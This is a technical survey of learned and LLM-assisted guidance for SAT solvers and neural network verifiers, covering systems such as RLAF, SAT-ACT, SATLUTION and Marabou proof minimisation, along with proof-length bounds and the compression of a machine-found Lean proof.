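Minimum proof length is one possible explanation, since random UNSAT formulas need exponentially long resolution refutations, but March's results suggest that Glucose's refutations were far longer than necessary. March refuted the same formulas in 27 seconds on average, while guided Glucose took 1,113 seconds. A solver can't derive more clauses than it has time for, so March's refutations were almost certainly much shorter. The theorem that establishes exponential length also gives no useful minimum for formulas with 400 variables.

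The floor might still explain why guidance didn't help March on random formulas. It is equally possible that March's look-ahead rule already captures whatever a fixed weight could add. The shortest refutations of these formulas are unknown, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The other explanation is that the networks for random formulas trained only on formulas with 200 variables, and their advice gets worse on larger ones. Some results count against this. On satisfiable random formulas with 400 variables, the same network still cut Glucose's decisions by 54%, and on colouring formulas, March's saving persisted at twice the training size. But the saving on satisfiable formulas may come mainly from the polarities. A good first value can lead straight to a solution, but it helps much less when the solver has to rule out both values. The weights for random UNSAT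 formulas may well have got worse even if the polarities did not.

Fixed advice may also matter less in a long CDCL search. On colouring formulas, the two solvers had networks trained on the same graphs, but Glucose's saving fell from 51% to 9% while March's barely changed. Tönshoff and Grohe found that the weights for the two solvers were strongly correlated (0.73 to 0.85, depending on the kind of formula), so the networks had learned similar things and the difference probably comes from how the solvers use the weights. Glucose accumulates learned clauses and conflict history as it searches, and the network's one-time output cannot adapt to them.

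Training Glucose on random formulas with 300 variables would directly test whether the small training formulas caused the drop in the saving at 400 variables. If they did, the saving would return to around 30%. At the speeds Tönshoff and Grohe report, the solver runs for this training would take about three weeks on their 48-core machine, compared with one to two days for the original training.

### Fewer decisions and less time

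On random UNSAT formulas with 400 variables, guidance reduced the number of decisions Glucose made by only 6%, but reduced its running time by 41%, from 1,896 to 1,113 seconds. The average time per decision dropped from 86 to 53 microseconds. Tönshoff and Grohe do not explain this drop. The guided solver may have learned shorter clauses, or its decisions may have forced fewer further assignments. Either would make each decision faster.

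The number of decisions is therefore an imperfect measure of both search cost and proof length. Proof length is affected because the refutation comes from the conflicts and the steps behind them. The published results list decisions and times but not conflicts, so it is unclear how much shorter Glucose's refutations became, if at all.

Training also used about 1,150 to 2,300 core-hours, plus time on the graphics chip, if all 48 cores were busy throughout the one or two days. Guidance saved Glucose about ten minutes per random formula with 400 variables, averaged over satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones, so it would take roughly 7,000 to 13,000 such formulas to recover the core-hours used in training. March would be a better choice for refuting that many random formulas, because it is about 70 times faster than unguided Glucose on unsatisfiable ones and needs no training.

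### Random and structured formulas

The savings were largest on the cipher formulas, which have the most structure. A reviewer of Graph-Q-SAT, an earlier learned branching rule, predicted something similar (NeurIPS, 2020). The reviewer wrote that real-world formulas often have small "backdoors", sets of variables that make the rest of the formula easy once the solver has set them, and that learning is more likely to bring impressive gains there. The reviewer also warned that the conflict-based scores of CDCL solvers are a weak baseline on random formulas, which applies to Glucose's 30% saving as well.

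Unsatisfiable cores may help explain the difference. A core is a subset of a formula's clauses that is already unsatisfiable, so a solver can ignore the rest. On colouring and cipher formulas, the variables that RLAF weighted highly were mostly in the core that Tönshoff and Grohe had extracted, although the network was not trained to find it. On almost all random unsatisfiable formulas, the extracted core contained every variable. Those cores were not minimal, but they give a solver no obvious set of variables to prioritise.

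Symmetry in a formula can also limit a GNN. Tönshoff and Grohe note that their network cannot distinguish parts of a highly symmetric formula. In pigeonhole formulas, one of the best-known families without short resolution proofs, any two pigeons can be swapped, and so can any two holes. The network therefore has to give every variable the same weight. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the branching order, so RLAF's weights have no effect on these formulas.

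### Earlier systems and a test of random guidance

NeuroCore, which Selsam and Nikolaj Bjørner built in 2019, trains a GNN to predict which variables belong to a core. During the search, it periodically replaces the solver's scores with these predictions. Tönshoff and Grohe point out that in Selsam and Bjørner's later tests, the gain from the trained network was barely distinguishable from that of an untrained one. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from changing the scores periodically, whatever the new values were.

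*NeuroBack* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead predicts the backbone, the literals that are true in every satisfying assignment, and uses it to set polarities. Only satisfiable formulas have a useful backbone. Tönshoff and Grohe trained their own network to predict the backbone. For March, its guidance was about as good as RLAF's on satisfiable random formulas, but it made the solver about 10% slower on unsatisfiable ones.

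*Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ImitSAT, which learns from finished solver runs. It deletes every decision that the solver later took back and trains a language-model-style network to predict the rest. The network reads the formula as text. During a new search, it supplies the first three or five decisions, and the solver then continues with its usual rule.

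The training formulas were all satisfiable, with at most 100 variables. For a satisfiable formula, the remaining decisions lead directly to a satisfying assignment, so replaying them amounts to looking up the answer. On random formulas with 100 variables, the replay needed only 3% of the original propagations (assignments that a clause forces). Unsatisfiable formulas have no satisfying assignment, and the replay still needed 97% of the propagations on pigeonhole formulas and 56% on PRET, another unsatisfiable family.

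ImitSAT itself has to predict these decisions. With three calls on satisfiable random formulas with 100 variables, the median formula needed 24% fewer propagations. On pigeonhole formulas, three calls did not reduce propagations, but five reduced them by 18%. The reduction on PRET formulas was much larger, at 58%, although the pigeonhole and PRET test sets each seem to have contained only four formulas.

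The network's early decisions mattered most. Zhang and colleagues found that the 24% saving fell to 13% when the solver made its first three decisions without the network. On 50 of the hardest random formulas with 61 to 100 variables, ImitSAT took 6.11 seconds and the unguided solver took 6.44. The unguided solver was a Python version of MiniSAT. The standard C++ version would run much faster, so the network's overhead would matter more.

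### Comparing decisions from the same state

*SAT-ACT* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares what happens when a CDCL solver makes different decisions at the same point in its search, which a finished run does not show. It stops the solver at up to six points. At each point, it tries up to 16 decisions (eight variables, each set to true and to false) and lets the solver continue from each one for a limited time.

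The program then compares the outcomes in pairs. It prefers decision A to decision B in any of these cases:

1. only A's run finished within the limit;
2. both finished, and A's run was no worse in conflicts, propagations, decisions and restarts, and better in at least one;
3. both finished, and A's run reached its result more directly, for instance without any further decision.

If the criteria disagree or none applies, the pair stays unranked. A GNN learns to score decisions from the ranked pairs. Its input also includes the current partial assignment and the learned clauses, so unlike RLAF's network, it can respond to the state of the search. The solver calls the GNN only three or five times per run.

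Sun and colleagues added their network and five earlier systems to the same modern solver, CaDiCaL. They tested all of them on formulas with 40 to 200 variables, half of them satisfiable. SR formulas come from NeuroSAT's random generator, and the other two families imitate features of industrial formulas, such as clusters of closely linked variables. This table gives the change in total conflicts, with five calls for every system except RLAF, which runs its network once:

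| System | SR | Community Attachment | Popularity-Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCore | −38% | −6% | −22% |
| ImitSAT | 0% | +2% | −2% |
| RLAF | −27% | −23% | −20% |
| SAT-ACT | −42% | −21% | −44% |

ImitSAT's saving disappeared on the stronger solver and the new formulas. SAT-ACT reduced conflicts by 37%, 24% and 29% on the unsatisfiable formulas alone, so its saving carried over to refutations.

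Part of the gain may have little to do with the ranked pairs. When Sun and colleagues trained the network only to imitate CaDiCaL's own decisions, it still reduced conflicts by 31%, 9% and 16%, although a perfect imitation would have changed nothing. CaDiCaL has little conflict history at the start of a search, so perhaps many reasonable networks can improve on its first few choices. A test with an untrained network, like the one for NeuroCore, would help check this explanation.

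The saving shrank again when Sun and colleagues applied the same networks, using three calls, to harder sets of larger formulas with up to 400 variables. The reduction in conflicts fell from 38% to 28% on SR, from 11% to 4% on Community Attachment and from 33% to 4% on Popularity-Similarity. On Popularity-Similarity, the median formula still needed only about half as many propagations, but the total barely changed because most of the solver's work went into a few very hard formulas that guidance did little to speed up.

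On the small formulas, SAT-ACT lost time overall. CaDiCaL often solves them in milliseconds, while the network's calls added 40 to 100 milliseconds. On large formulas this overhead matters less, so Sun and colleagues trained another network on formulas from the SAT Competition, the field's annual contest, from 2017 to 2022. They tested it on all 1,200 formulas from the main tracks of 2023 to 2025, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each:

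| Solver | SAT solved | UNSAT solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | 397 | 371 | 768 |
| CaDiCaL with SAT-ACT | 393 | 380 | 773 |

The guided solver refuted nine more formulas than plain CaDiCaL and found satisfying assignments for four fewer. The guided solver solved 21 formulas that plain CaDiCaL did not, compared with 16 the other way around, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the 752 formulas that both solved, guidance reduced the total time, including time spent waiting for the network, by 10%.

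### Language models that rewrite the solver

A language model can also change the solver's code, which adds no overhead at run time. Sun, Ye and colleagues present AutoModSAT in *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025). They divided a solver into modules so that a model could rewrite its heuristic functions, and used an evolutionary search to keep the versions that performed well. They report a 40% improvement over the original solver and 30% over the best existing solvers. Neither figure separates SAT from UNSAT formulas.

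In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let Claude models edit entire solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers that entered the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of about 70 cycles, one model planned a change and another wrote the code. A checker then tested every satisfying assignment and refutation. Solvers that passed ran on all 400 formulas from that competition.

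The three best new solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400 formulas from 2025, which had not been used in this process. The winner and runner-up of that year's competition solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. The new solvers also had lower average times on both the satisfiable and the unsatisfiable formulas, counting each timeout as twice the time limit. Yu and colleagues put the total cost below $20,000, most of it for about 90,000 hours of processor time.

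The measure of success affected which type of formula the system got better at solving. When the feedback was mainly the number of formulas solved, the models concentrated on unsatisfiable formulas. After Yu and colleagues added average times to the feedback, the models shifted towards solving satisfiable formulas faster. People also repaired serious errors and suggested the broader ideas in the later cycles, so the system wasn't fully automatic.

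### Reasoning beyond resolution

RLAF, ImitSAT and SAT-ACT change only the solver's decisions, so they add no reasoning beyond resolution. Neither do new heuristic functions that only choose among resolution steps the solver could already take.

SATLUTION's changes are more varied. Some choose which of several possible clauses the solver learns from a conflict, or control how much effort it spends shortening clauses. These changes stay within resolution. Another change stores clauses more compactly, which makes each step faster without changing the proof.

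The exception is BreakID, a program that finds symmetries in a formula and adds clauses to exclude equivalent assignments. These clauses do not follow from the formula by resolution, so they can make shorter proofs possible. However, people wrote BreakID, and one of the five starting solvers already included it. The models only integrated it with other techniques. Yu and colleagues say that it made some additional hard, structured formulas solvable, but the code had become too entangled for them to measure the effect of each change. It is therefore unknown how much of the best new solver's 13-formula lead over the 2025 winner depended on symmetry.

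## Learned guidance in neural network verifiers

Neural network verifiers also search by splitting a claim into cases, and they need a rule for choosing the next split. Their search effort is easier to interpret than a SAT solver's in one respect, because when a basic branch-and-bound verifier proves a true claim, every case it examines becomes part of the proof. The number of cases therefore measures both the amount of search and the length of the proof it found.

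### A proof from root to leaves

Take a network with two inputs, x between −2 and 2 and z between −1 and 1. Its three hidden neurons compute

a = max(x, 0), b = max(x − 1, 0), c = max(z, 0),

and its output is y = a − 2b − c. The claim is that y stays below 1.25. All three ReLUs are unstable, because the input of each can be positive or negative. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It relaxes each ReLU, replacing it with linear inequalities that allow slightly too much. If a ReLU's input s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output t satisfies t ≥ 0, t ≥ s and t ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l). For the first neuron, the last inequality is a ≤ (x + 2)/2.
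2. It uses linear programming to find the largest y that these inequalities allow. The answer is 1.5, at x = 1, where the relaxation permits a = 1.5 although the real neuron outputs 1. Since 1.5 is above 1.25, the bound does not prove the claim. The real network outputs at most 1 at x = 1, so this is not a counterexample either.
3. It splits on the first neuron. If a is off, then a = 0 and y ≤ 0, which closes the case.
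4. If a is on, then a = x. Adding the inequalities b ≥ 0, b ≥ x − 1 and c ≥ 0 gives 2b + c ≥ x − 1, so y ≤ 1. This closes the other case and completes the proof.

```
bound 1.5: split on a
├── a off: y ≤ 0, closed
└── a on:  y ≤ 1, closed
```

The three inequalities in step 1 describe a triangle. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) shows that this triangle is the tightest convex region around the ReLU's graph given only l and u.

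For each closed leaf, the verifier records how to combine the inequalities into a contradiction. In step 4, it adds the three inequalities, using each once. The Farkas lemma, a classical result, guarantees that such a combination exists whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. Gokavarapu also proves that a leaf with d variables never needs more than d + 1 of the inequalities. Each leaf therefore takes little work to record and check, and the length of the proof depends mainly on the number of leaves.

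If the verifier had split on c first, both halves would have kept the bound of 1.5 and needed a further split, so the proof would have had four leaves instead of two. In the worst case, the tree has 2^k leaves for k unstable ReLUs. A branching rule that halves the tree would then let the verifier handle only one more unstable neuron for the same work, and an 80-fold reduction would allow about six more.

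### Encoding a Boolean formula in a network

Exact verification is hard in the worst case because a network with one hidden layer can encode a Boolean formula. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a construction with four ReLUs per clause. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. A literal has the value of its variable's input, or 1 minus that value if the literal is negated. For a clause whose literals have the values p, q and r, the network adds to its output

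(2/3) × [max(p − 1/2, 0) + max(q − 1/2, 0) + max(r − 1/2, 0)] − max((p + q + r)/3 − 1/3, 0).

When every input is 0 or 1, each true literal contributes 1/3 to the first part. With two true literals the second part subtracts 1/3, and with three it subtracts 2/3. A clause therefore adds exactly 1/3 if at least one of its literals is true, and nothing otherwise. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output, so inputs in between give no advantage. For a formula with m clauses, the largest possible output is

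(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

The output thus stays below m/3 for every input exactly when the formula is UNSAT. For example, three variables allow eight clauses with three literals each, and every assignment violates exactly one of them. The corresponding network has 32 ReLUs, and its output never exceeds 7/3.

A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore decide SAT quickly. By the same construction, if some proof system had short proofs of all true claims about networks, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability. That is impossible if NP ≠ coNP, so every proof system for such claims would lack short proofs for some family of networks.

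### Adding random noise to the weights

The construction depends on carefully chosen weights, so one might hope that a little random noise would destroy it. Something similar happens in linear programming, where the simplex method is slow on some specially built problems but fast on average after small random changes to them.

Soltanalian shows that this hope fails for exact verification, at least when the noise is small. An adversary picks any network with weights between −1 and 1. Every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, and is rounded to a fine grid. No exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on all such networks unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Researchers commonly assume that NP is not contained in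 BPP, but, like P ≠ NP, this is unproved.

The proof starts from formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses violated under every assignment. A 2001 theorem by Johan Håstad implies that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard. The largest outputs of the corresponding networks differ by at least m/30, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. The combined noise in all the weights shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average. Both numbers grow in proportion to m, so the margin still exceeds the average effect of the noise in large networks, and the probability that noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8). If the formula were only one clause short of satisfiable, the margin would stay constant while the effect of the noise grew.

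The theorem concerns worst-case networks, so it doesn't show that trained networks are hard to verify. Soltanalian notes that fast methods may exist for networks with few unstable neurons or with large margins from training. The theorem bounds running time, not proof length.

### A lower bound on the number of leaves

For a basic verifier, a short argument gives an unconditional lower bound on proof length. It adapts one that Robert Jeroslow published in 1974 about integer programming. Take an odd number n of inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the network

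y = max(x1, 0) + … + max(xn, 0) − max(x1 + … + xn, 0).

If the positive inputs add up to P and the negative ones to −N, then y = P − max(P − N, 0), which is the smaller of P and N. Because n is odd, either the positive inputs or the negative ones number at most (n − 1)/2. So y is at most (n − 1)/2, and the claim that y < n/2 − 1/4 is true.

Suppose a verifier relaxes each ReLU separately with the triangle, computes each ReLU's range from the input region and the splits, and splits only on ReLUs. Suppose also that in one case it has fixed at most (n − 1)/2 of the first n neurons as on and at most (n − 1)/2 as off. If the "on" neurons have input 1 and the "off" neurons have input −1, enough neurons remain free to make the n inputs sum to zero. The triangle allows a free neuron with input x to output (x + 1)/2, and this formula also gives the correct outputs of the fixed neurons, 1 and 0. The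 first n outputs can therefore add up to n/2 while the last ReLU outputs zero. The relaxed bound is at least n/2, so the case stays open.

Every leaf must therefore have at least (n + 1)/2 splits above it, so the tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) leaves. With n = 101, the network has 102 ReLUs and the proof needs more than 2 × 10^15 leaves. No branching rule, hand-designed or learned, can get below this bound. The claim is easy to prove directly, as shown above, so the length comes from the verifier's rules. Like Haken's theorem about pigeonhole formulas, the bound applies to one proof system and to specially built instances. Neither this bound nor Soltanalian's theorem gives a minimum proof length for a network trained on data.

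### Learned branching

Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a graph neural network to choose which ReLU to split on. Their verifier uses the triangle relaxation for its final bound and splits only on ReLUs, so the exponential bound above applies no matter which branching rule it uses.

The network learns to imitate strong branching, a method that tries candidate splits, computes the bounds for both halves and picks the split that improves them most. Suppose a case has a bound of −2 and the verifier needs a bound of at least zero to close it. If a split gives one half a bound of −1 and closes the other, it removes half the shortfall in the first and all of it in the second, for an average score of 0.75. Strong branching usually gives small trees, but solving two linear programs for every candidate is far too slow for normal use. The trained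 network predicts the ranking instead. It treats the network under verification as a graph, with one node per neuron, and passes information forwards and backwards through the layers. If its choice improves the bounds too little, the verifier uses a hand-designed rule instead.

Lu and Kumar tested this on image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The claims were that no small change to a photograph would make the classifier prefer a particular wrong label. The base classifier had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, while a wide one had more neurons per layer and a deep one had more layers. Only the base classifier supplied training examples. The baseline was BaBSR, the best hand-designed rule available, and the two verifiers differed only in the branching rule:

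| Test set | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, learned | Time, BaBSR | Time, learned | Timeouts, BaBSR | Timeouts, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 579 | 286 | 545 s | 273 s | 0% | 0.2% |
| Base, medium | 1,405 | 583 | 1,370 s | 592 s | 0% | 0.4% |
| Base, hard | 2,494 | 995 | 3,128 s | 1,577 s | 41.3% | 21.6% |
| Wide | 843 | 387 | 4,137 s | 2,368 s | 0% | 12.7% |
| Deep | 417 | 209 | 4,016 s | 2,309 s | 0% | 4.8% |

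Letting the network keep learning during each verification run cut the average number of branches by a further 5% to 18%.

These gains are in completing proofs. Lu and Kumar chose perturbation sizes at which BaBSR either proved the claim or ran out of time, so the tests contained no known counterexamples. Both rules used the same relaxation, so the smaller trees reflect lower search overhead. The saving rose from a factor of 2.0 to 2.5 on harder claims from the base classifier, whereas the learned guidance for the SAT solver Glucose lost most of its advantage on larger random formulas.

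The average branch counts somewhat overstate the learned rule's advantage, because they cover only the claims that all the tested methods proved. On the wide classifier, the learned rule timed out on about one in eight claims that BaBSR proved. BaBSR's lack of timeouts is weak evidence in its favor, since Lu and Kumar used BaBSR to select those claims. Average time includes the timeouts, and the learned rule still reduced it by 43% on the wide classifier.

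### Choosing which case to examine next

A branching rule determines how to split a case. A verifier also has to choose which open case to work on next, and two systems from 2025 try to improve that choice. Both use hand-designed rules and do not train on earlier runs.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, introduced ABONN, which first examines the cases that look most likely to contain a counterexample. It gives each open case the score

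0.5 × depth / number of ReLUs + 0.5 × bound / worst bound.

A deep case scores higher because fewer of its ReLUs still need relaxing, so an apparent violation is more likely to be real. A very negative bound also raises the score. In a small example by Fukuda and colleagues, the first split produces cases with bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. ABONN continues with the second and finds a real counterexample there, after examining five cases instead of the seven that the ordinary search examines. ABONN also adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited, to avoid relying too heavily on the score.

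*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes Oliva, a system that uses a similar score. One version always follows the more promising branch. The other sometimes picks a branch at random, but less often as the search goes on. Repeated runs of this second version found some counterexamples that ABONN missed.

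Both teams compared their system with the same basic verifier, which examined cases in the order it created them. The entries show how many problems this verifier solved within 1,000 seconds and how many the new system solved. The Oliva entries are for the version without random choices.

| Network | ReLUs | ABONN | Oliva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two layers | 512 | 95 → 92 of 112 | 96 → 95 of 100 |
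| Digits, four layers | 1,024 | 59 → 57 of 104 | 65 → 67 of 78 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 3,172 or 4,852 | 27 → 106 of 115 | 42 → 154 of 173 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 26 → 75 of 101 | 40 → 131 of 196 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 23 → 67 of 120 | 33 → 92 of 143 |

(The two papers give different neuron counts for the base network.)

The gains on the CIFAR-10 networks are large, but most of them probably come from finding counterexamples. The search can stop at the first counterexample to a false claim, so a good search order may save nearly all the work. To prove a true claim, the verifier has to close every leaf, and the finished tree is the same in any order if the branching rule always splits a given case in the same way.

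Oliva's separate results for true and false claims mostly fit this pattern. On false claims, its median speed-up was roughly 2.5 times on the base network and 3 times on the deep one, while on true claims it was about as fast as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 81 times, but the median over all problems was 2.2 times.

ABONN likewise made no difference on true claims about the smaller digit network. It was faster on true claims about the deep CIFAR-10 network, which surprised Fukuda and colleagues. They suggest that the new order led the branching rule to better splits, but they have not tested this.

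The trees were also far smaller than the worst case. More than half of the trees the baseline built in the Oliva tests had between 50 and 1,000 nodes, although the networks had up to 6,756 ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues chose the perturbation sizes to avoid trivial problems. The time limit also kept the trees from growing very large, so the node counts don't show how big the trees for the unsolved problems would become.

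### Tighter bounds and VNN-COMP 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the main public comparison of verifiers, which is held annually, and ranks α,β-CROWN first of 13 tools. It solved fewer of the CIFAR-10 problems than ABONN and Oliva in the tests above, but those tests ran on an eight-core machine with no graphics chip listed, and α,β-CROWN relies on graphics chips for its speed.

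Its developers describe three main methods. It pushes linear bounds through the layers on a graphics chip, which takes much less computation than solving a linear program for each case. It tightens these bounds by adjusting their slopes for each problem. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out some of the impossible values a relaxation allows. The developers mention branch and bound but no learned branching rule. People designed all of these methods, and the verifier optimises the slopes for the current problem without training on earlier ones.

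ACT, a verifier by two of the researchers behind ABONN and Oliva, draws on similar tree-search methods. It came tenth, but this is weak evidence against those methods. The final score adds up results from all the benchmarks, and ACT entered only 14, while α,β-CROWN entered every one. The ranking also doesn't show which verifier is best at completing proofs, because a correct counterexample earns the same ten points as a correct proof.

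The number of unstable ReLUs is a better guide to the difficulty of a claim than the number of parameters. One of the benchmarks uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but a sufficiently small input region leaves most ReLUs stable even in a network that large.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, measured the effect of tighter bounds in Marabou, another verifier. A relaxation that treats each ReLU separately ignores how the neurons depend on one another. In the opening example, a and b both depend on x, and a − b can never exceed 1. Adding this inequality gives

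y = (a − b) − b − c ≤ 1,

which proves the claim without a single split. Joint inequalities of this kind are expensive to compute for every group of neurons. Shmuel and Katz therefore compute them only for a few, which they select with existing hand-designed branching rules. The new version of Marabou solved 49% more problems than the original on classifiers of handwritten digits, with 17% less running time.

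A joint inequality changes the rules of the proof system, so it can make the shortest proof shorter. The exponential lower bound above does not apply to verifiers that use such inequalities.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Engineers can also reduce the computation needed for verification by training the network differently. They can train it to keep the input of each neuron well above or well below zero throughout the region, which makes more of the ReLUs stable. They can also train it to leave a large margin between the correct label and the others, so that even a loose bound proves the claim. Reducing the number of unstable ReLUs from 40 to 20 lowers the worst case from about 10^12 leaves to about 10^6, a far larger reduction than a branching rule that halves the tree.

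The resulting proof applies only to the new network, which is enough if people will use that network in place of the original.

Lu and Kumar trained their classifiers for robustness before testing the branching rule, so their twofold saving applies to networks that were already easier to verify than usual. They also note that enlarging the region makes verification harder at first, but that a counterexample can be easy to find in a very large region. The hardest claims involve medium-sized regions, where many ReLUs are unstable and the claim may still be true.

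Training a network to be provably robust usually lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with methods from the early 2020s to be provably robust to changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value classified only about half of the unaltered images correctly, compared with well over 90% for ordinary training. The loss of accuracy is smaller when the network only has to withstand smaller changes.

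### Proofs that another program can check

VNN-COMP doesn't require a proof from a verifier that reports a claim as true. The organisers check counterexamples by running the network, and they accept a "true" verdict unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A verifier loses 150 points for an incorrect answer, but it receives no penalty for an error that no other tool exposes. Verifiers are complicated programs that round their numbers, so such errors are a real possibility.

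Marabou can record a proof for a separate checker. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) measured these proofs and developed ways to shorten them. A recorded proof contains the tree of splits and, for each leaf, a vector of multipliers that produces the contradiction. It also contains lemmas, which are tighter bounds on individual neurons that the verifier derived, and each lemma needs its own vector.

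The verifier records lemmas before it knows whether it will need them. Isac and colleagues start from each closed leaf and trace the lemmas its contradiction uses, then the lemmas those depend on. Any lemma not reached this way can be removed. A second step removes lemmas that a leaf uses but could do without. For example, suppose the multipliers show that a quantity that must equal zero is at most −2. If removing a lemma raises that bound to −1, there is still a contradiction, so the leaf does not need the lemma.

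This table shows the average number of vectors per proof and the average time to check a proof, before and after both steps:

| Benchmark | Neurons per network | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 7.8 s |
| Control systems | 65 to 198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Digit classifier | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
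| Wine classifier | 112 | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Text classifier | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

The averages cover only problems that every tested version of Marabou solved, so they leave out the hardest ones. Isac and colleagues used all the competition benchmarks on which the proof-producing version ran reasonably well, and the largest network in these benchmarks had 1,750 neurons. Verifiers that don't record proofs can handle much larger networks.

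Shortening proofs also let Marabou complete more of them. On the collision-avoidance networks, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 problems and proved 82 claims. The first step deletes unused lemmas during the run. With that step alone, Marabou never ran out of memory and proved 107 claims, although 29 problems hit the time limit. On the problems that every version solved, the two steps together typically made verification itself slower, by up to 24%.

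The minimised proofs keep every leaf, since each one covers inputs that no other leaf rules out. The method therefore removes redundant lemmas but does not shrink the tree of splits. On the collision-avoidance problems, the original proofs contained at least 5.7 times as many vectors as necessary. The shortest possible proofs may be much shorter than the minimised ones, because different splits could have produced a smaller tree.

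In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose to shrink the tree by first merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network has error intervals wide enough to cover every possible output of the original. One part of the proof shows that the claim holds for the smaller network, and the other shows that the smaller network covers the original. Elboher and colleagues expect shorter proofs because fewer neurons should mean fewer splits, but they have not yet measured proof length. If the merged network is too coarse, it may violate a claim that holds for the original, and the verifier then has to restore some of the detail and try again.

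## Shorter proofs, by compression and by stronger proof systems

Removing redundant lemmas made Marabou's proofs about neural networks up to nearly six times shorter. Machine-written Lean proofs can shrink much further. The most extreme case so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which lost more than 99% of its lines within five days with no change to the theorem or Lean's rules.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

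The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of it, found with Anthropic's Claude. The Lean and mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog. They had used two independent tools to compare the theorem with mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and had run several proof checkers on an exported copy of the proof. A separate formal proof shows that two of these checkers never accept an incorrect argument, provided that set theory is sound.

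On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version produced with colleagues and Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the rewritten version proves the same five theorems, with identical statements. Its compact edition passed every check, including runs through six kernels.

The published line counts are hard to compare because some include comments and blank lines. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, tracked total lines, while Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, also gives the lines of code alone for the new editions:

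| Version | Date | All lines | Code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 November | 17,507,967 | – |
| After community trimming | 26 November | 13,737,791 | – |
| Readable edition | 25 November | 477,927 | about 300,000 |
| Compact edition | 25 November | about 113,000 | about 76,000 |

By total line count, the compact edition is about 155 times shorter than the original. Sernau compares 76,000 lines with about 15 million, which makes it about 200 times shorter. Dividing 17.5 million by 76,000 gives 230, but this compares every line of the original with only the code in the new version.

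Sernau described expanding the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplifying it across the boundaries between files, and then packing the result into definitions again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, which let the new version drop everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, a statement in algebraic number theory. Deleting unused code would not have shortened the proof this much, because most of the original's lemmas were used somewhere and a much shorter proof had to be built without them. According to Jay, one community project found that it could save at most about 8% by deleting unused code, and its trimmed version never compiled.

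The readable edition then stopped shrinking. Dehaye counted more than 2,000 further accepted changes by 27 November, but the proof still had about 480,000 lines, and the number of declarations (definitions and proved statements) behind the final theorem had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye suspects that the effort had reached a local minimum, where small edits no longer help and shortening the proof would take a bigger change. The compact edition already had a quarter as much code, so the plateau is poor evidence that the shortest proof was near. Jay also quotes an online comment by another developer, who had used an OpenAI model to complete about 70% of a proof in 35,000 lines. The whole proof would take 50,000 lines at that rate, though the remaining 30% could well be harder.

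The shorter proof also raises the lower limit on the overhead of the original search. If the number of proof steps fell roughly in proportion to the number of lines, the limit is now about 200 times higher, even though the computation used in that search hasn't changed. Claude had the long proof to work from, so the rewrite doesn't show that it could have found the short one from scratch with little computation.

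### Why a found proof gives only an upper bound

Proofs of ordinary benchmark problems can also be shortened. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to simplify Lean proofs without human examples of simplification. The model proposes shorter versions of a proof, Lean rejects the incorrect ones, and the successful versions become training data. Given a new proof, the trained model repeats this process, starting each round from the shortest version so far.

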